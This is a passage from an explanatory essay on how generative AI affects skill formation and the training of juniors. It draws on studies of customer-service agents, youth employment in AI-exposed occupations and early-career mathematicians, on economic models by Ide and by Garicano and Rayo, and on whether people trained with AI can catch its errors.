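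During outages, agents who had been using the assistant still finished their chats faster than before they had it, and those who had followed its suggestions closely kept more of the gain. The agents had apparently learned something from it. The best agents did not have to explain their habits, because the model found useful patterns in what they wrote, much as Cho and colleagues' model later did with the maths tutors.

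Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wiles and colleagues in which AI helped consultants without technical training do data science, but the consultants could no longer do it once the AI was gone. The researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton. One possible reason support agents kept more of their skill is that they read each suggestion, decide whether to send it and soon see how the customer reacts, many times a day. Someone who receives a finished analysis can pass it on without going through any of the steps.

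The outages show that agents retained speed, but not that they could recognise a bad suggestion. It is also unclear where the next good habits will come from, because the assistant learned from people who had become good without it. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that most of today's gains from AI similarly depend on experts who developed their judgement before AI existed. If the best agents now do slightly worse work, or if new products bring problems that nobody has yet learned to solve, old conversations will be a poorer guide.

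### Fewer young workers in exposed occupations

People also need a job in which to learn. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month to compare occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of their work language models could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

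The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a fall of 13%, using a statistical model that allowed for changes affecting whole firms. The 19% is a simple comparison, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show how much the shortfall has grown. By the simple measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025 and has grown by four percentage points since.

Companies mostly made this adjustment by hiring fewer young people, and young workers in jobs exposed to AI did not become more likely to leave or be dismissed. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, with no similar fall where they mainly use it to support their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not find widespread job losses across the economy.

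They also tried to separate occupations that depend on tacit knowledge from those that depend on knowledge taught from books. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations where book knowledge mattered more, while employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster where tacit knowledge mattered more. This fits the idea that companies still want experienced judgement but hire fewer of the people who might later acquire it. But the measure is crude, because they inferred tacit knowledge largely from how much work experience and on-the-job training an occupation requires.

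Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides AI, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some rival explanations. They compared young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, allowing for one difference at a time and then for several together:

| Difference between occupations allowed for | Remaining gap for ages 22 to 25 (percentage points) |
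|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Amount of remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. It also persists when technology firms or computer occupations are excluded, so a slump in technology hiring can't fully explain it. The role of remote work is still disputed, because Lambert and Schindler found, using different data, that it accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI.

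Allowing for education halves the gap, and after allowing for all three differences, what remains could be due to chance. The reason is unclear. Something unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. But language models are also particularly good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, so allowing for education may remove part of AI's own effect.

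Occupations exposed to AI did unusually well early in the pandemic and had lost that advantage by November 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. A simple return to normal should have ended there, but the decline continued for more than three years. For 2022 to 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll records, which overrepresent large firms. In national survey data it was 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their figures are not an estimate of what AI caused.

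Researchers disagree about how much AI has affected employment and pay so far. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) summarises several studies. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that American firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9% relative to other firms, while senior employment was unaffected. Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish workers widely adopted chatbots and reorganised their tasks, with little measurable effect on earnings. Johnston and Makridis found gains in jobs and pay for younger American workers, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues have argued that those data may not be detailed enough.

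As with the nuclear weapon designers, a fall in junior hiring would reduce the number of experienced reviewers only years later. But the number of juniors only roughly predicts the number of future experts, since a firm could hire fewer juniors and train them better, or recruit people from other occupations later.

### Early-career mathematicians

Some people who do have training positions are considering leaving them. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, conducted between 17 September and 8 October. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Nearly all responded before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems.

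Brandenberger and colleagues warn that the data collection was not rigorous. The survey spread through departmental mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. The question also didn't measure how far the probability had fallen, so someone who went from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone who has decided to leave.

In the written answers, one mathematician said their first paper came about because an older graduate student needed somebody to do simple but tedious calculations. AI could do those calculations now, the respondent wrote, but by doing them the respondent had gained a research project, learned a great deal and found a mentor for the rest of the doctorate. The respondent wanted supervisors to keep giving students such projects even when ChatGPT could do them.

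Another respondent had published papers that were essentially write-ups of proofs found by AI, and considered them good for a CV but nothing to be proud of. Someone else feared that employers would come to expect dozens of papers from people who did not fully understand them. If that happens, it will be harder to tell from a publication list whether its owner can judge a proof. The strain on reviewing was among respondents' most widely shared concerns, whatever their opinion of AI.

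### Ide's model of who learns from whom

The younger student in that story did some calculations for the older one and got a mentor in return. Ide models what happens to this exchange across a whole economy when machines can do the calculations.

In the model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Experts differ in skill, and each needs several novices to do the routine tasks that a machine can't do. Novices all start out the same and acquire exactly the skill of the expert they work beside. In the next period, they take on novices of their own.

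Novices would pay a lot to learn from the best experts, but they have no savings and cannot borrow. A lender can't repossess a skill if the borrower fails to repay, and when the skill is tacit, it is hard even to verify that the borrower has acquired it. Novices can therefore pay only by accepting low wages, and wages cannot fall below zero. In practice, a wage close to zero might mean very long hours for modest pay, as with junior bankers. Even at such low wages, more novices want to work for the best experts than those experts need.

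A toy case, simpler than the model itself, illustrates one possible effect of automation. An expert of skill 10 employs four novices and produces 10 units of output. A machine then takes over half of the routine work, at no cost and exactly as well as a novice would do it. The expert now needs only two novices, so an expert of skill 5, who could not find any before, hires the other two.

| Toy case | Novices learning from skill 10 | Novices learning from skill 5 | Output | Average skill of the next generation |
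|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 4 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| After automation | 2 | 2 | 15 | 7.5 |
| After automation, if the better expert can run two projects | 4 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

In the middle row, output has risen by half and all four novices still have jobs, so employment figures would show no problem. But the next generation is less skilled because half of it learned from a worse teacher. In Ide's model, the harm comes entirely from whom the novices practise with, whereas people often worry that automation deprives novices of practice. The novices in the model get as much practice as before.

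The harm in the toy case lasts only one generation. The next generation has two experts of skill 10 and two of skill 5, and the better two can take on all four of the following novices. The harm lasts in Ide's model because there are always some experts far better than the rest, whose methods have not yet spread. If each expert takes on *n* novices, output in the long run grows in every generation by a factor of

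*n*^θ

where θ is between 0 and 1 and is larger when the very best experts are further ahead of the merely good. Automation reduces *n*, so the best methods spread more slowly in every later generation.

Suppose automation reduces the number of novices per expert from *n* to *m*, and machines are *k* times as productive as novices. After *t* generations, output compared with what it would have been without the change is

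*k*^(*n* − *m*) × (*n*/*m*)^(1 − θ) × (*m*/*n*)^(θ*t*)

The first part is the gain from using better machines. The second is the gain from putting the released novices to work with previously idle experts. The last part starts at 1 and shrinks with every generation as the effects of worse teaching accumulate. With the values Ide uses for illustration (*n* = 1.7, *m* = 1.2, *k* = 2 and θ = 0.5), output is about 68% higher at first, but the advantage is gone after three generations. These values are not estimates for any real economy, so the formula shows how a reversal could happen but can't be used to predict when.

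Experts have little reason to keep training novices when a machine can do the novices' work. Working under one of the best experts may be worth far more to a novice over a lifetime than the expert saves by using the machine, but the novice has no way to pay for the position. The expert therefore chooses the machine, and society can end up poorer in the long run even though each person decided sensibly. Ide suggests subsidising junior jobs that give access to good mentors, or taxing or limiting some uses of automation at entry level.

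Automation can also have the opposite effect, as in the last row of the table. If machines save the best experts enough supervision time, those experts can run more projects and take on at least as many novices as before. Ide finds that this scale effect is weak when machines are only slightly better than novices, or when supervising the remaining novices still takes up most of the expert's time. It can outweigh the replacement of novices when machines save a lot of time that experts can use for other projects. A senior engineer who has to read everything the juniors and the AI produce may not have that time.

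Ide considers other assumptions that make automation less harmful. Some routine tasks, like wrapping meat in the supermarkets that Lave and Wenger described, teach nothing, so machines can take them over without reducing what novices learn. An expert with fewer novices may also teach each of them better.

Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better than the scale effect, but concedes that the employment studies do not track where the affected juniors went. Reports of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them are only anecdotal. Studies in other settings suggest that such moves can matter. Oyer found that economists who entered a weak academic job market started at lower-ranked institutions and were less productive researchers years later. Emanuel and colleagues found that, at a large American company, young engineers who sat near experienced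 colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code.

### When an apprenticeship stops paying for itself

Ide assumes that someone will take on every novice and asks who it will be. Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, ask whether a single expert will still want to train a single novice. As in Ide's model, the novice cannot pay for training or credibly promise to pay later. The expert recovers the cost by teaching slowly and profiting from the novice's work in the meantime.

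Rayo explains in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) how AI changes this bargain. A novice who can do only what AI does almost for free is no longer worth anything to the expert, but a well-trained person can do more with AI than without it. In a law firm, junior associates might start on advanced work at once and finish their training sooner, which would leave the partners less time to profit from them. However, associates near the end of their training could also bill for more than before.

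Garicano and Rayo compare what a fully trained person produces using AI with what AI produces alone. If the first is more than *e* (about 2.72) times the second, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. For example, if AI alone can do work worth $100,000 a year, a trained person using it would have to produce about $272,000, and twice that if AI's own output doubled. Below this threshold, the expert has less knowledge left to sell, training becomes shorter, and further advances in AI could make it collapse. Another version of *Training in the Age of AI* replaces AI's own output with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform it.

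The two models imply different warning signs. In Garicano and Rayo's model, the sign would be a fall in the number of training positions, like the one in the payroll records. In Ide's, it would be juniors moving to less skilled mentors, which could happen even if the number of positions stayed the same. Ide allows experts to differ and follows the consequences over generations, while Garicano and Rayo show how the length of training changes. Both treat expertise mainly as a way to produce more. A company that does the same may undervalue people who can check AI, because good reviewers often contribute by preventing failures, which rarely shows up in billing.

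### Whether people trained with AI can catch its errors

Shen and Tamkin's questions about finding errors come closest to a test of oversight, but participants answered them within about an hour of first using Trio, and the errors were not ones an AI system had made in real work. The colonoscopy study counted the growths doctors found and did not test whether the doctors noticed when the AI was wrong. The customer-service study measured how quickly agents worked during outages, and the payroll records count jobs.

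*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* explains why this gap is hard to close. Controlled experiments can measure what people learn, but only on a small scale. AI companies' records cover far more people, but show only what they did with AI, not what they could do without it.

People who learn with AI might be better at catching some of its errors because they see so many of its outputs, which is how frequent users of language models learned to recognise AI-written text. But someone who has always had the model's answer may never have learned what a correct answer requires.

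Chatbots came into wide use only at the end of 2022, so even people who have trained with them since then have about four years' experience, less than the weapon designers thought a newcomer needed just to become useful. None of these studies has measured how well people who learned their trade with AI catch its errors years later.
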